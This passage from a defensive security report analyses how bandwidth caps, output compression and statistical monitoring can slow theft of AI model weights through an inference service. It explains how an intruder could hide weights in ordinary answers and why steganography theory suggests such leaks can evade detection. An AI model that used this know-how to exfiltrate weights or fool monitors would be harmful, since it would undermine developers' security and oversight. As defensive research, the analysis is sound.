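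Slowing traffic that reaches the cap lets a theft in progress continue at the permitted rate. Cutting the connection stops the theft but also stops the service, so an ordinary surge could cause an outage. A reasonable compromise is to slow traffic automatically and alert a person, who decides whether to disconnect.

### Who may raise the cap

A growing company would have to raise a tight cap routinely. If traffic doubles every five or six months, as it recently has on Google's APIs, demand grows from 1 to 1.2 TB a day in about six weeks. At that point the example bucket no longer refills. Demand would reach the flat cap of 3 TB a day in eight or nine months.

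Emergencies are more dangerous, because an intruder can create one. A thief who uses up the allowance slows the service for everyone, and the staff who keep it running will want to raise the cap at once, which would let the thief copy out more of the weights. So the people under pressure to restore the service shouldn't be able to raise the cap alone. A developer could require someone from the security team to approve the change too, and allow it to be made only at the device itself, so that an intruder on the network can't make it.

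Granting a fixed amount of extra data instead of a higher rate would also help. An emergency grant of 0.5 TB adds 0.5 TB to what a thief could take, whereas doubling r from 1.2 to 2.4 TB a day adds 1.2 TB every day until someone lowers it. For a planned launch, the developer can approve the increase in advance, with an end date.

Before granting a higher cap, staff can check whether incoming requests have risen along with outgoing data. A surge in output alone is suspicious, but a matching rise in requests is only mildly reassuring, since an accomplice can send requests too.

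### Taking the place of real answers

So far the thief has used only the allowance that customers leave unused. The reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* who asked whether people would notice a day of failed requests also argued that how much a thief can take depends on how large the buffer for traffic spikes is and how long an obvious attack can continue. Rinberg defended the full cap as a worst case that holds even if nobody is paying attention.

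Between these extremes, a thief could replace a small share of real answers with stolen data. If customers need d bytes a day and the thief displaces a share f of them, the most that can leave in t days is:

stolen data ≤ b + (r − d + fd) × t

The table applies this to a 3 TB model whose customers again need 1 TB a day. For the flat cap, b is zero and r is 3 TB a day.

| Share of real answers displaced | Flat cap of 3 TB a day | Bucket (r = 1.2 TB a day, b = 0.5 TB) |
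|---|---|---|
| None | 36 hours | 12.5 days |
| 1% | 36 hours | 11.9 days |
| 10% | 34 hours | 8.3 days |
| All | 24 hours | 2.1 days |

Displacing real answers hardly helps a thief under the loose cap, because the headroom is already twice as large as the real traffic. Under the bucket, displacing a tenth of the answers cuts the time needed to steal the weights by a third. The tighter the cap, the more a thief gains by displacing real answers, and the more the defender needs to know whether customers are getting them.

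If an attacker displaced every answer, the service would shut down and users would complain within minutes. Displacing a smaller share might pass for ordinary unreliability. In *BurstGPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded 213 days of requests through a regional provider of OpenAI's models. On average, more than 5% of conversation requests to ChatGPT failed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares companies that host openly available models and finds that their share of slow responses ranged from below 0.3% to nearly 5%. An extra 1% of missing answers would be far more noticeable at the most reliable of these companies.

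If the failure rate rises by a full percentage point, staff may blame an overload or a software fault before they suspect a theft, since either can cause a rise of that size. Chance is a smaller problem. If a service handles a million requests a day and 5% of them fail independently, random variation typically moves the daily failure rate by about 0.02 percentage points, so a full-point rise would be unmistakable. If the service's traffic totals 1 TB a day, 1% of it is 10 GB a day, and carrying out 1 TB through that share alone would take 100 days.

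Answer quality may also vary with the time of day. According to *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), providers under heavy load may shorten inputs or send requests to a cheaper version of the model. A monitor should therefore compare each hour with the same hour in other weeks, since a dip in quality may be normal in the afternoon but not at four in the morning.

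A server's own reports can also mislead the monitor. Some of the hosting companies in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* returned an empty reply or an error message under a code that means success, so a monitor that only counted codes would have missed those failures. An intruder who controls a server can make it report anything. The monitor can avoid relying on these reports by sending test requests from outside, as a customer would, and reading the answers.

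If a thief stays within the headroom the cap leaves for busy periods, every customer still gets an answer and the service appears to work normally. The defender then has to notice that more data is leaving than the number of requests would explain. That comparison fails if the thief hides data inside answers that still satisfy the customer, because the total amount of data doesn't change.

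## Can legitimate output be compressed so that the cap can be lower?

A cap has to be high enough to let customers' answers through, so a developer who compresses those answers can lower the cap by the same proportion. A thief then needs proportionally longer to copy the weights.

### How prediction saves space

Text compresses well because it is predictable, and Shannon used this link in 1951 to estimate the entropy of English, as *LLMZip* (2023) recounts. A language model makes predictions as part of its ordinary work. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a compressor can use these probabilities to give likely tokens short codes. With an ideal code, a token with probability p takes up

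bits = −log₂ p

*Waiting to Decompress* (Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model given the text "the quick brown". The model might assign "fox" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.1 and "cat" 0.05. Recording "fox" then takes about 0.5 bits, "dog" 3.3 bits and "cat" 4.3 bits.

Bits can't be split, so arithmetic coding encodes a whole passage as a single number between 0 and 1 rather than encoding each token separately. The encoder divides that interval among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's slice, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the passage. Any number inside the final slice identifies the whole passage. A predictable passage leaves a wide slice, so a number inside it can be written with few digits. The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions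 to recover the tokens.

Gzip, a standard compression program, shrinks most text to about a third of its size. Language models compress text further, especially text that other language models wrote. In *Lossless Compression of Large Language Model-Generated Text via Next-Token Prediction*, Mao, Pirk and Xue (2025) tested 14 models on eight collections of such text and reached compression ratios above 20, compared with 3 for gzip.

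### Where the compressor goes

Greenblatt's design places a copy of a small language model on each side of the metered boundary. Inside, the large model writes an answer, and a compressor encodes it using the small model's probabilities. The compressed bits cross the boundary, and a decoder outside uses the other copy to restore the text and pass it to the customer. Because that copy is outside the protected network, the small model has to be one whose theft the developer can accept, such as an openly available model.

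An intruder who sabotaged the compressor would garble customers' answers but would not get data past the cap any faster.

Chatbots display answers as they write them, but sending every token in its own message would add more data in labels than in text. Greenblatt suggested bundling the answers to, say, 128 requests and sending about ten tokens of each at a time, so that the whole bundle needs only one short label.

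Greenblatt's 2024 proposal included an early test that Fabien Roger ran on Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. Smaller models compressed the answers of larger ones to less than 1 bit per token, compared with the usual estimate of 2 bytes, or 16 bits. For a given gap in size between the two models, compression improved as both grew. Greenblatt had optimistically assumed 0.1 bits per token, but this still looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write text that the small one predicts well. The test was also fairly easy because the large models always chose their most likely token. Commercial services usually choose with some randomness, which takes extra bits to record.

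### Exact compression of real chats

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested the idea on real conversations between people and chatbots. Using Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size. They then sorted the conversations by subject and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each of ten subjects. With the matching adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. A live service would have to pick the adapter automatically. Software that used only the customer's prompt picked the right adapter 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10 because even a wrong adapter usually helps.

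"Original size" here means about 15 bits per token, close to the 2 bytes used in the usual traffic estimates. A ratio of 0.09 is therefore about 1.4 bits per token.

The table shows how much the result depends on the text. The last column assumes a 1 TB model and 1 TB of daily traffic before compression. It also assumes that the cap is lowered to match the compressed traffic and that the thief uses the whole cap.

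| Text | Ratio without adapter | Ratio with matching adapter | Days to copy the model, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, average of ten subjects | 0.18 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Chat, roleplay and fiction | 0.11 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Chat, code and technical | 0.28 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Second chat collection (WildChat) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Wikipedia | 0.176 | 0.148 | 7 |

Without adapters, chatbot text and Wikipedia are almost equally compressible. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that chatbot text is about twice as compressible, but they compare chats compressed with adapters to Wikipedia compressed without them. How much an adapter helps probably depends on how closely its training text resembles the text it compresses. This is clearest for technical chat, where the matching adapter reached 0.10 and the other nine averaged 0.20.

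A developer could train adapters on its own traffic, if its customer agreements allow that, and might get better compression than these public collections suggest. It would have to retrain the adapters as its models and customers changed.

### Shorter answers

A developer can compress output further by rewording it, since a customer rarely needs one exact sequence of words. Rinberg and colleagues asked Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then to rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. Mistral-7B compressed the original solutions to 7.3% of their size. The rewritten solutions compressed to 3.9% of the original size, or 3.4% when Opus wrote ten versions and the software kept the most compressible.

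Rewriting a solution to be shorter reduces its compressed size by less than its length, because the phrases removed are predictable and would have taken few bits anyway. In one typical case with the smaller model Haiku, the solution shrank from 2,100 characters to 590, but each remaining character took nearly twice as many bits, so the compressed size fell by about half.

Choosing the most compressible version barely changed the share of correct final answers. Rinberg and colleagues did not test whether people could still follow the reasoning. They acknowledge that a brief version may be harder to follow, and that favouring compressible text could work against explanations that are long for good reason.

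### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Haiku attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the boundary, because Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions. In one case, Haiku had misread the phrase "10 times more" in a word problem, asked whether its reading was right, and corrected itself after Opus answered "no".

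Ten bits is 0.06 to 0.4% of the size of a full answer from Opus, depending on the test. On problems that Haiku failed and Opus could solve, the method produced a correct answer 23 to 72% of the time on the easier tests and 7 to 38% of the time on the harder ones.

Much of this improvement did not come from Opus. Rinberg and colleagues also had Haiku answer its own questions, which transfers nothing from the large model:

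| Test | Problems | Solved after Haiku answers itself | Solved after Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7% | 8% |

The headline figure of 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku alone reached 67% on them. In 31% of the successful cases, Opus answered "yes" to every question, so Haiku seems to have needed only to check its own work. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent gains. Having Opus write the questions as well helped more on some tests, raising the success rate from 38% to 52% on short programs and from 8% to 13% on the expert questions. But this wouldn't save bandwidth in practice, because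 Opus's questions would also have to cross the boundary.

It is also unclear how much help Opus had. According to the main text, Opus could see the correct solution when it answered, but according to an appendix, these results were based on Opus's own solution. In a separate comparison, removing the correct solution and letting a grading model end the questioning early reduced the average success rate from 26.6% to 22.0%, and the rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 7.8% to 1.3%.

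### What the ratios mean for a thief

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* converts the ratios into worst-case times for stealing a 1 TB model when normal traffic is 1 TB a day. The last column shows one day divided by each measured ratio.

| Method | Text tested | Ratio | Published estimate | Calculated from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | any | 1 | 1 day | 1 day |
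| Small model | chat | 0.18 | 5 days | 5.6 days |
| Small model with adapters | chat | 0.09 | 10 days | 11 days |
| Brief rewrite | competition mathematics | 0.034 to 0.039 | 20 days | 26 to 29 days |
| Ten questions | mathematics, science and code | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days (hypothetical) | 250 to 1,700 days |

These estimates cover different kinds of traffic, so they are not successive savings. The estimates of 5 and 10 days apply to text that resembles the chat collections, while those of 20 and 250 days apply to test problems whose answers a program can check. The 20-day estimate comes from doubling a round figure of 10 days for mathematics and code. Nobody has tried the question method on advice, creative writing or other open-ended requests.

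The 250-day figure also depends on the question method working every time. If the method handles half of the traffic at a ratio of 0.004 and the other half falls back on exact compression at 0.09, the average ratio is 0.047 and the worst-case time is 21 days. If it handles 90% of the traffic, the worst-case time is still only about 80 days, because the other 10% of answers accounts for most of the compressed bits.

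To know when to fall back, the protected side can run Haiku itself and inspect the answer the customer would receive, but it has to recognise a bad one. When Rinberg and colleagues had a model grade the revised answers to graduate-level science questions, it accepted 90% of them early, though fewer than 9% of the final answers were correct. A customer who received a wrong answer this way would have no sign that anything had gone wrong. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calls silent failure unacceptable in most sensitive settings and says the question method is not ready for production. Exact compression avoids this problem because the customer gets the same words the large model wrote.

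Compression can weaken the defence if the developer doesn't lower the cap. Suppose customers use all of a 1 TB daily cap, and compression cuts their traffic to 0.09 TB. Under the old cap, a thief can take 0.91 TB a day without displacing any customers' answers, and copy the model in 26 hours. If the developer lowers the cap to 0.09 TB, the theft takes 11 days even if stolen data takes the place of every answer.

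In practice the cap needs some room above that for surges in demand and for changes in what customers ask about. If many customers switched from roleplay to technical questions, compressed traffic could double without anyone sending more requests.

Google's APIs produce an estimated 9.2 TB of output a day, and at that rate a 3 TB model could be stolen in under eight hours. Compressing legitimate output to 0.09 of its size would allow a lower cap, which would lengthen the theft to three and a half days. Even then, a thief who could compress the weights by a factor of five to ten would need only 9 to 17 hours. If output from Google's APIs keeps growing at its recent pace, the growth would cancel a tenfold saving in about a year and a half.

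### Computing time and matching machines

The compressor and the decoder must each run a language model over every token. Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) reached 181 kilobytes of text per second on one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, using a model with half a billion parameters, in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*. Their speed is measured in plain text, at about 4.5 bytes per token. At that speed, compressing the 500 billion tokens in 1 TB of daily traffic would take about 145 such chips, and restoring them would probably take a similar number, which is a small fleet for a leading AI company.

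However, that fast compressor shrank plain text only sevenfold, to about 5 bits per token. That is 0.3 times the 2-byte estimate, so the worst-case time would be about three days. Mistral-7B has 14 times as many parameters. If the compute needed grows in proportion, matching Mistral-7B's compression would take about 2,000 of these chips on each side.

Adams and colleagues consider the method impractical wherever delay matters, but they had databases in mind. A chatbot writes more slowly than a database returns data, and the decoder can keep up as long as the small model runs faster than the large one. Rewriting causes more delay, because the customer has to wait for the full draft and then for the short version.

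Exact compression also requires both copies of the small model to calculate the same probabilities. Chips can round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together, as Kipf and colleagues explain, and one small mismatch can garble everything after it. Developers can fix this by using identical hardware, software and batch sizes for both copies, or by sending a few extra bits to keep the copies synchronized, using a method from *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026). In a test by Rinberg and colleagues, this method added about 0.3 bits per token. On text that otherwise takes 1.4 bits per token, the extra bits would cut the worst-case time from 11 days to about nine. The method was too slow to finish in tests by Adams and colleagues.

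### Code, pictures and sound

Results for code vary widely. Without an adapter, code was the least compressible subject in the chat collection, but Adams and colleagues compressed published Python libraries 11-fold, more than they compressed English. Agents produce a mixture of code, commands and file contents, which neither study measured. Some legitimate output, such as encrypted files or random passwords, barely compresses. If such material made up 5% of traffic and the rest compressed to 0.09 of its original size, the worst-case time would fall from 11 days to a little over seven.

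Better compression would help less with images and sound. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used a 70-billion-parameter language model to compress image fragments to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The standard lossless formats, PNG and FLAC, reached 58.5% and 30.3%. Switching from those formats to the language model would allow a lower cap, so a theft would take about a third longer for images and nearly twice as long for speech. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (Chen, 2025) reports that a language model adapted to images also beats more specialised compressors. But many services already send images and sound in formats that discard detail to save space, so lossless compression would save them less. In the estimates by Brown and colleagues, adding one image a day to each user's text multiplied total traffic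 by about 50, far more than any of these methods could offset.

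## What does information theory say about how much can pass unnoticed?

Counting bytes does not reveal data hidden inside normal answers. Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since the 1970s. They first tried to limit its speed, and later worked out how much data a sender can hide before a statistical test would detect it.

### Judging a leak by its speed

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. The possible leaks ranged from a file that the owner could read later to the program's effect on the computer's speed. Lampson called the effect on speed a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. He called the bill for the service a "legitimate" channel, which has a proper purpose but can also carry hidden information.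 A chatbot's answers are a legitimate channel in this sense.

Lampson pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a wrong answer from a program, which gives the customer evidence. Complete isolation would prevent leaks but was impractical, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who could accept some leakage, the less demanding alternative was "to bound the capacity of the covert channels".

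The US government later put numbers on this idea in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for computers that handle classified data. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the criteria first appeared in August 1983, and the Defense Department adopted them in December 1985. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, calls a channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because closing them could be expensive and slow the system for legitimate users. It recommends that administrators be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

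These thresholds suit small secrets. The table shows what each rate means for a 256-bit encryption key and for a 1 TB model.

| Rate | Data leaked in a year | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 394 MB | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | 3.9 MB | 4.3 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | 0.39 MB | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |

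At 100 bits per second, the rate considered high under the criteria, a leak would release only 0.04% of a 1 TB model in a year. A developer protecting weights can therefore tolerate much faster leaks than the criteria allowed. Stealing 1 TB over 200 days would require about 463,000 bits per second, more than 4,600 times that rate, but this would be only 0.5% of the traffic of a service that sends 1 TB a day.

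The old thresholds still matter for small files and for large services with many channels. At 100 bits per second, a private add-on of 10 to 200 MB would leak in nine days to six months. The thresholds apply to each channel separately, so if 10,000 servers each leaked a different part of a 1 TB file at 100 bits per second, the whole file would leak in 93 days.

### How much a channel can carry

Lampson observed that even a very faint effect on a computer's speed can carry a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly. This follows from Shannon's theory of channel capacity. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry reliably, in bits per use or per second, and it is zero only when the output does not depend on the input. A channel that sends one bit per use and gets 10% of them wrong has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per use. If it gets 49% wrong, its capacity is still about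 0.0003 bits per use, or about one reliable bit for every 3,500 sent.

For data hidden in a model's answers, entropy sets an upper limit:

information in the hidden message ≤ entropy of the output that carries it

If the receiver can work out the message from the output, different messages must produce different outputs, so the output has to be at least as unpredictable as the message. A secret key shared in advance can disguise the message but can't raise this limit. For example, a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 have an entropy of about 81 bits, so a sequence with the same statistics can hide at most that much.

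Rinberg and colleagues use this bound as the starting point for their own limits on theft. They add that existing methods for hiding data in a language model's text can come close to the bound, as long as nobody changes the text in transit.

The compression results give a rough value for the bound. Ordinary chat compressed to about 1.4 bits per token with a matching adapter, so its entropy is at most about that. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day, or 500 billion tokens, could hide at most 88 GB a day in answers that have the same statistics as ordinary chat. Sending out a 1 TB model this way would take at least 11 days.

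The calculation for a cap lowered to match compressed traffic gives the same minimum time, because compression leaves only the unpredictable part of the text, which is the only part that can hide a message. However, filling a capped link displaces every customer's answer, whereas a thief who hides data at the entropy limit can still give every customer a plausible answer.

The bound applies only to a sender who wants the output to look normal. An intruder willing to send gibberish could use the full 2 bytes per token and finish in a day. The 1.4-bit figure is also an average over ordinary conversations. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the accomplice who chooses the requests may also choose the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. A cautious defender would therefore calculate the bound from the least predictable traffic the service allows.

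### Telling honest traffic from altered traffic

Detection is usually modeled on a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter they exchange and will separate them at any sign of a secret message. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), which builds on a 1998 conference paper, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden knows how likely each letter is if the prisoners are innocent and if they are hiding something, and has to decide which explanation fits better.

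The warden can err by accusing innocent prisoners (a false alarm) or by letting a hidden message through (a miss). A warden who never raises an alarm has a false-alarm probability of 0 and a miss probability of 1, which add up to 1. The sum is also 1 for a warden who decides by tossing a coin, so a useful test has to bring it below 1.

How far below depends on how different the two kinds of traffic are. One measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, usually written D. For each possible message, take the logarithm of its probability in honest traffic divided by its probability in altered traffic. D is the average of these logarithms over honest traffic:

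D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of message x in honest traffic, and q(x) is its probability in altered traffic. With natural logarithms, D is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero, and Cachin calls the hiding method perfectly secure because the warden learns nothing by reading the letters.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, combine two standard results to turn D into a limit on any detector:

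false-alarm probability + miss probability ≥ 1 − √(D ÷ 2)

For example, suppose honest traffic consists of fair coin tosses, and a sender's interference makes heads come up 51% of the time. Each independent toss then adds about 0.0002 nats to D. The last column of the table shows the sum of errors that the best possible test would actually achieve, calculated with a normal approximation.

| Tosses observed | D in nats | Sum of errors guaranteed by the bound | Sum of errors for the best test |
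|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | at least 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | at least 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 2 | at least 0 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | no limit | 0.002 |

A warden who sees 100 tosses can do little better than guess, but one who sees 100,000 is almost certain to be right. The bound is most informative when D is small. Once D reaches 2 nats, the bound no longer guarantees that the warden will make any mistakes, though even the best test may still make some.

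Cachin also shows that a warden who must never accuse an innocent person will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D), where D is the divergence in bits. At 1 bit, the warden misses at least half of all hidden messages, and at 10 bits, at least 1 in 1,024. A real alarm has to allow some false positives, and how many it can allow depends on how much traffic there is and how many people can investigate.

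Cachin also warns that these results depend on how accurately honest traffic is described. A perfectly encrypted message looks exactly like random bits, so it would be undetectable among prisoners who normally exchange random bits, "but no warden would allow the prisoners" to do that. Similarly, if an AI service lets customers receive encrypted files or long random strings, no statistical test can tell that output from well-encrypted weights. The developer may, however, be able to ban such output or put it under a separate, lower cap.

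### The square-root law

In the coin example, a sender who keeps the same bias forever is eventually caught, because the evidence adds up with every toss. To stay hidden in more traffic, the sender has to interfere less with each toss. The amount follows from the way D responds to small changes. Doubling the bias makes D four times as large, so for a small bias b, D is about 2b² nats per toss. Over n tosses the bound becomes:

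false-alarm probability + miss probability ≥ 1 − b√n

To keep the sum above 0.9, the sender can set b to 0.1 ÷ √n. This adds nb = 0.1√n heads on average, or 1 extra head in 100 tosses, 10 in 10,000, and 100 in a million. With 100 times the traffic, the sender can make only 10 times as many changes at the same risk.

According to the square-root law, the information a sender can hide securely is proportional, in the long run, to the square root of the space available (Ker 2010, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*). Ker suggested after experiments in 2004 that capacity grows more slowly than the space, and proved a version of the law in 2006. If the hidden message grows faster than the square root of the space, a detector exists that is as accurate as the warden (the party looking for hidden messages) likes, and if it grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes almost useless. The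 law also holds, under mild conditions, when a sender spreads the message over many separate files and the warden combines the evidence from all of them.

Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio, where a sender hides a weak signal in background noise. The sender can pass a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. A sender who attempts more is either detected with near certainty or unable to get the message through reliably. The total number of hidden bits grows without limit as n increases, but the number per use shrinks towards zero, so the channel's capacity in the usual sense is zero.

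If the square-root law applied to weights, it would greatly help defenders. Suppose a thief can hide 1 GB in one day's traffic at an acceptable risk. At a constant rate, 1 TB would take 1,000 days. Under the square-root law, a thief keeping the total risk at that level could hide only about 19 GB in a year, and 1 TB would take a million days, or about 2,700 years.

Shrinking the weights would matter even more under the square-root law, because the time needed grows with the square of the file's size. A copy ten times smaller would take one-hundredth of the time, which in this calculation is still 27 years.

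### What the law assumes

Ker's simplest version of the law assumes that the traffic consists of independent random bits, that the hidden message changes each bit independently, and that changed bits follow different statistics from unchanged ones. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to traffic in which each item depends on the one before. In text, the dependence reaches much further, since the end of an answer depends on its beginning. Ker conjectured that the law also holds for data in which the influence of distant items fades exponentially. Experiments with the image detectors of the time also fitted the law.

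The sender and receiver also need to share a secret key. In Ker's setting, the key has to grow at least in proportion to the message, or the warden can detect the message more reliably than the square-root law suggests. Bash and colleagues likewise assume a long enough shared secret.

The growth rate varies a little between settings. Bash and colleagues note that without noise on the line, a sender who changes about √n items can hide about √n × log n bits. Going from a billion items to 100 billion would then allow about 12 times as much hidden data instead of 10.

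The law also assumes an ideal warden, who knows the exact statistics of honest traffic and never discards evidence. A real developer's customers change from month to month, and if ordinary changes in demand can move some statistic by 1%, a shift of that size doesn't prove theft, however long the developer watches. A monitor that judges each day separately doesn't accumulate evidence, so a thief can hide the same amount every day and face the same risk each time. Ker wrote in 2010 that researchers did not yet know any good strategies for combining evidence, and called this a very practical problem.

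*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such laws "with a pinch of salt", because in other models the hidden message can grow in proportion to the traffic. It attributes the difference to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) show in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* that, for the kind of channel used in radio, the square-root law holds if no random mixture of signals looks exactly like silence to the warden. If one does, the sender can transmit all the time without changing what the warden sees, and the proof of the law no longer applies.

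### When the sender holds the model

A server that answers customers is always sending output, so detection depends on whether an intruder can imitate normal answers. Ker calls a hiding method perfect if its output has exactly the same distribution as honest output. D is then zero however long the theft continues, so no evidence accumulates and the hidden message can grow in proportion to the traffic. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2008) derives formulas for the capacity of such methods.

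*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains why this exception exists for steganography but not for the radio setting of Bash and colleagues. A radio sender can only add a signal to existing noise, while someone hiding data in a file can rewrite the file. The exception holds even when the warden knows what normal files look like, so a better statistical description of honest traffic would not remove it.

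Researchers who worked with photographs had good reason to consider perfect hiding unrealistic, because nobody knows the exact probability of every possible photograph. Filler and colleagues argued that neither the sender nor the warden has perfect knowledge of such a source, so perfect methods for complex digital media would probably never exist.

With text from a language model, however, an intruder on the inference server has the model itself and can compute the exact distribution of honest answers to any request, token by token. The square-root law is therefore a poor basis for a security guarantee here. A defender should plan for a constant rate of theft, up to the entropy bound.

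An intruder might not achieve such a rate. Software mistakes or a slightly wrong copy of the service's settings would make D larger than zero, and the evidence would then accumulate. Cachin shows that the best test's chance of missing a constant-rate leak falls exponentially with the amount of traffic. Statistical monitoring is still worth having against careless thieves, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to stop careful ones.

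### Tests that run in a reasonable time

Cachin's definition of perfect security allows the warden unlimited computing power, but cryptographers usually require only that a message be safe from anyone with realistic resources. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn applied this weaker standard to hidden messages in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). They proved that messages can be hidden from every efficient test if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

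The theorem assumes a strong warden. In Hopper and colleagues' definition, the warden knows the method, lacks only the secret key, can collect as many honest samples as time allows, and can even choose the message to be hidden. The warden must then tell whether a given stream contains that message or is honest. The warden's advantage is the difference between its chances of saying "hidden" in the two cases. As the key gets longer, the advantage of any efficient test shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length.

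This key can be much shorter than the message, unlike in Ker's version of the square-root law. The two results are compatible because Ker assumes a warden with unlimited computing power, while Hopper and colleagues assume one whose computing power is limited.

The theorem requires the traffic to be somewhat unpredictable. Hopper and colleagues divide the traffic into blocks and require every possible block to have a probability below one half, whatever came before it. This condition uses minimum entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome, and is stricter than requiring the same amount of ordinary entropy. The coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 would need blocks of at least 69 tosses. A model's answer to a request for the capital of France might never meet the condition, because one answer is much more likely than all the others.

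The theorem also assumes that the sender can draw honest samples freely, repeat a draw independently, and go back to an earlier point. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their results, because a person who has just written one reply can't write a second as if the first had never existed, and a real warden could take advantage of that. But a language model's operator can restart it from the same point any number of times. An intruder on an inference server therefore comes much closer to the theorem's ideal sender than a human correspondent does.

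In a later version of the paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that one-way functions and the ability to sample the channel are also necessary for secure steganography. A defender can't do much about one-way functions, and an inference server has to sample from its model to generate answers.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that data such as weights can be hidden in a model's output as long as basic cryptography works. They expect that a careful adversary could get close to the theoretical limit in practice. Training a better classifier on the text alone can't rule this out.

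### What the defender can still change

The theorem of Hopper and colleagues concerns whether a hidden message is detectable. It does not let anyone hide more than the entropy of the output. The cap and the entropy bound therefore still work together, even against a perfect sender:

hidden data per day ≤ tokens the thief receives per day × entropy per token

An intruder can hide data in every answer, but an accomplice can collect it only from the answers they can read. Most answers go to other customers, so unless the accomplice can read those too, the theft is limited by the accomplice's own share of the traffic. The table uses 1.4 bits per token and a service that sends 500 billion tokens a day. The last row assumes the 10 billion output tokens a month estimated for OpenAI's heaviest internal user.

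| Traffic that accomplices receive | Minimum time to pass 1 TB |
|---|---|
| All of it | 11 days |
| 10% | 114 days |
| 1% | 3 years |
| One account as heavy as OpenAI's top internal user | 48 years |

A smaller stolen copy would shorten these times proportionally. With 1% of the traffic and a copy five to ten times smaller, a theft would take four to eight months. A hundred accounts that each receive as much output as the one in the last row could receive the full 1 TB in about six months. Even if the answers looked perfectly natural, the developer could still investigate who owns the accounts, limit how much each receives, and look for groups that behave alike.

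A defender can also alter the traffic. Hopper and colleagues recount that postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences in case they carried a hidden message. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) calculates that, for one kind of noisy channel, enough added noise reduces the secure capacity to zero.

Research on watermarks, hidden marks that identify a text's origin, suggests how much altering a language model's answers could slow a thief. Watermarks are meant to survive editing, and according to Rinberg and colleagues even the highest-capacity methods carry only about 1 bit for every 128 bits of entropy. At that rate, a thief who received all of the traffic in the example would need four years instead of 11 days to get 1 TB. That rate is for known methods, however, and a thief might do better. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages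 can survive a warden whose power to change the text is limited. A developer would need a trusted machine outside the intruder's control to reword the answers, and customers who asked for working code or exact quotations would object to many of the changes.

The remaining option is to give the detector more information. Cachin cites a standard result that processing data can't increase D. A filter for improbable text, which reduces an answer to a single score, may therefore lose evidence and can't add any. The same result implies that a detector that also sees other information, such as the request, can distinguish honest from altered traffic at least as well as one that sees only the answer, because it can ignore the extra information.

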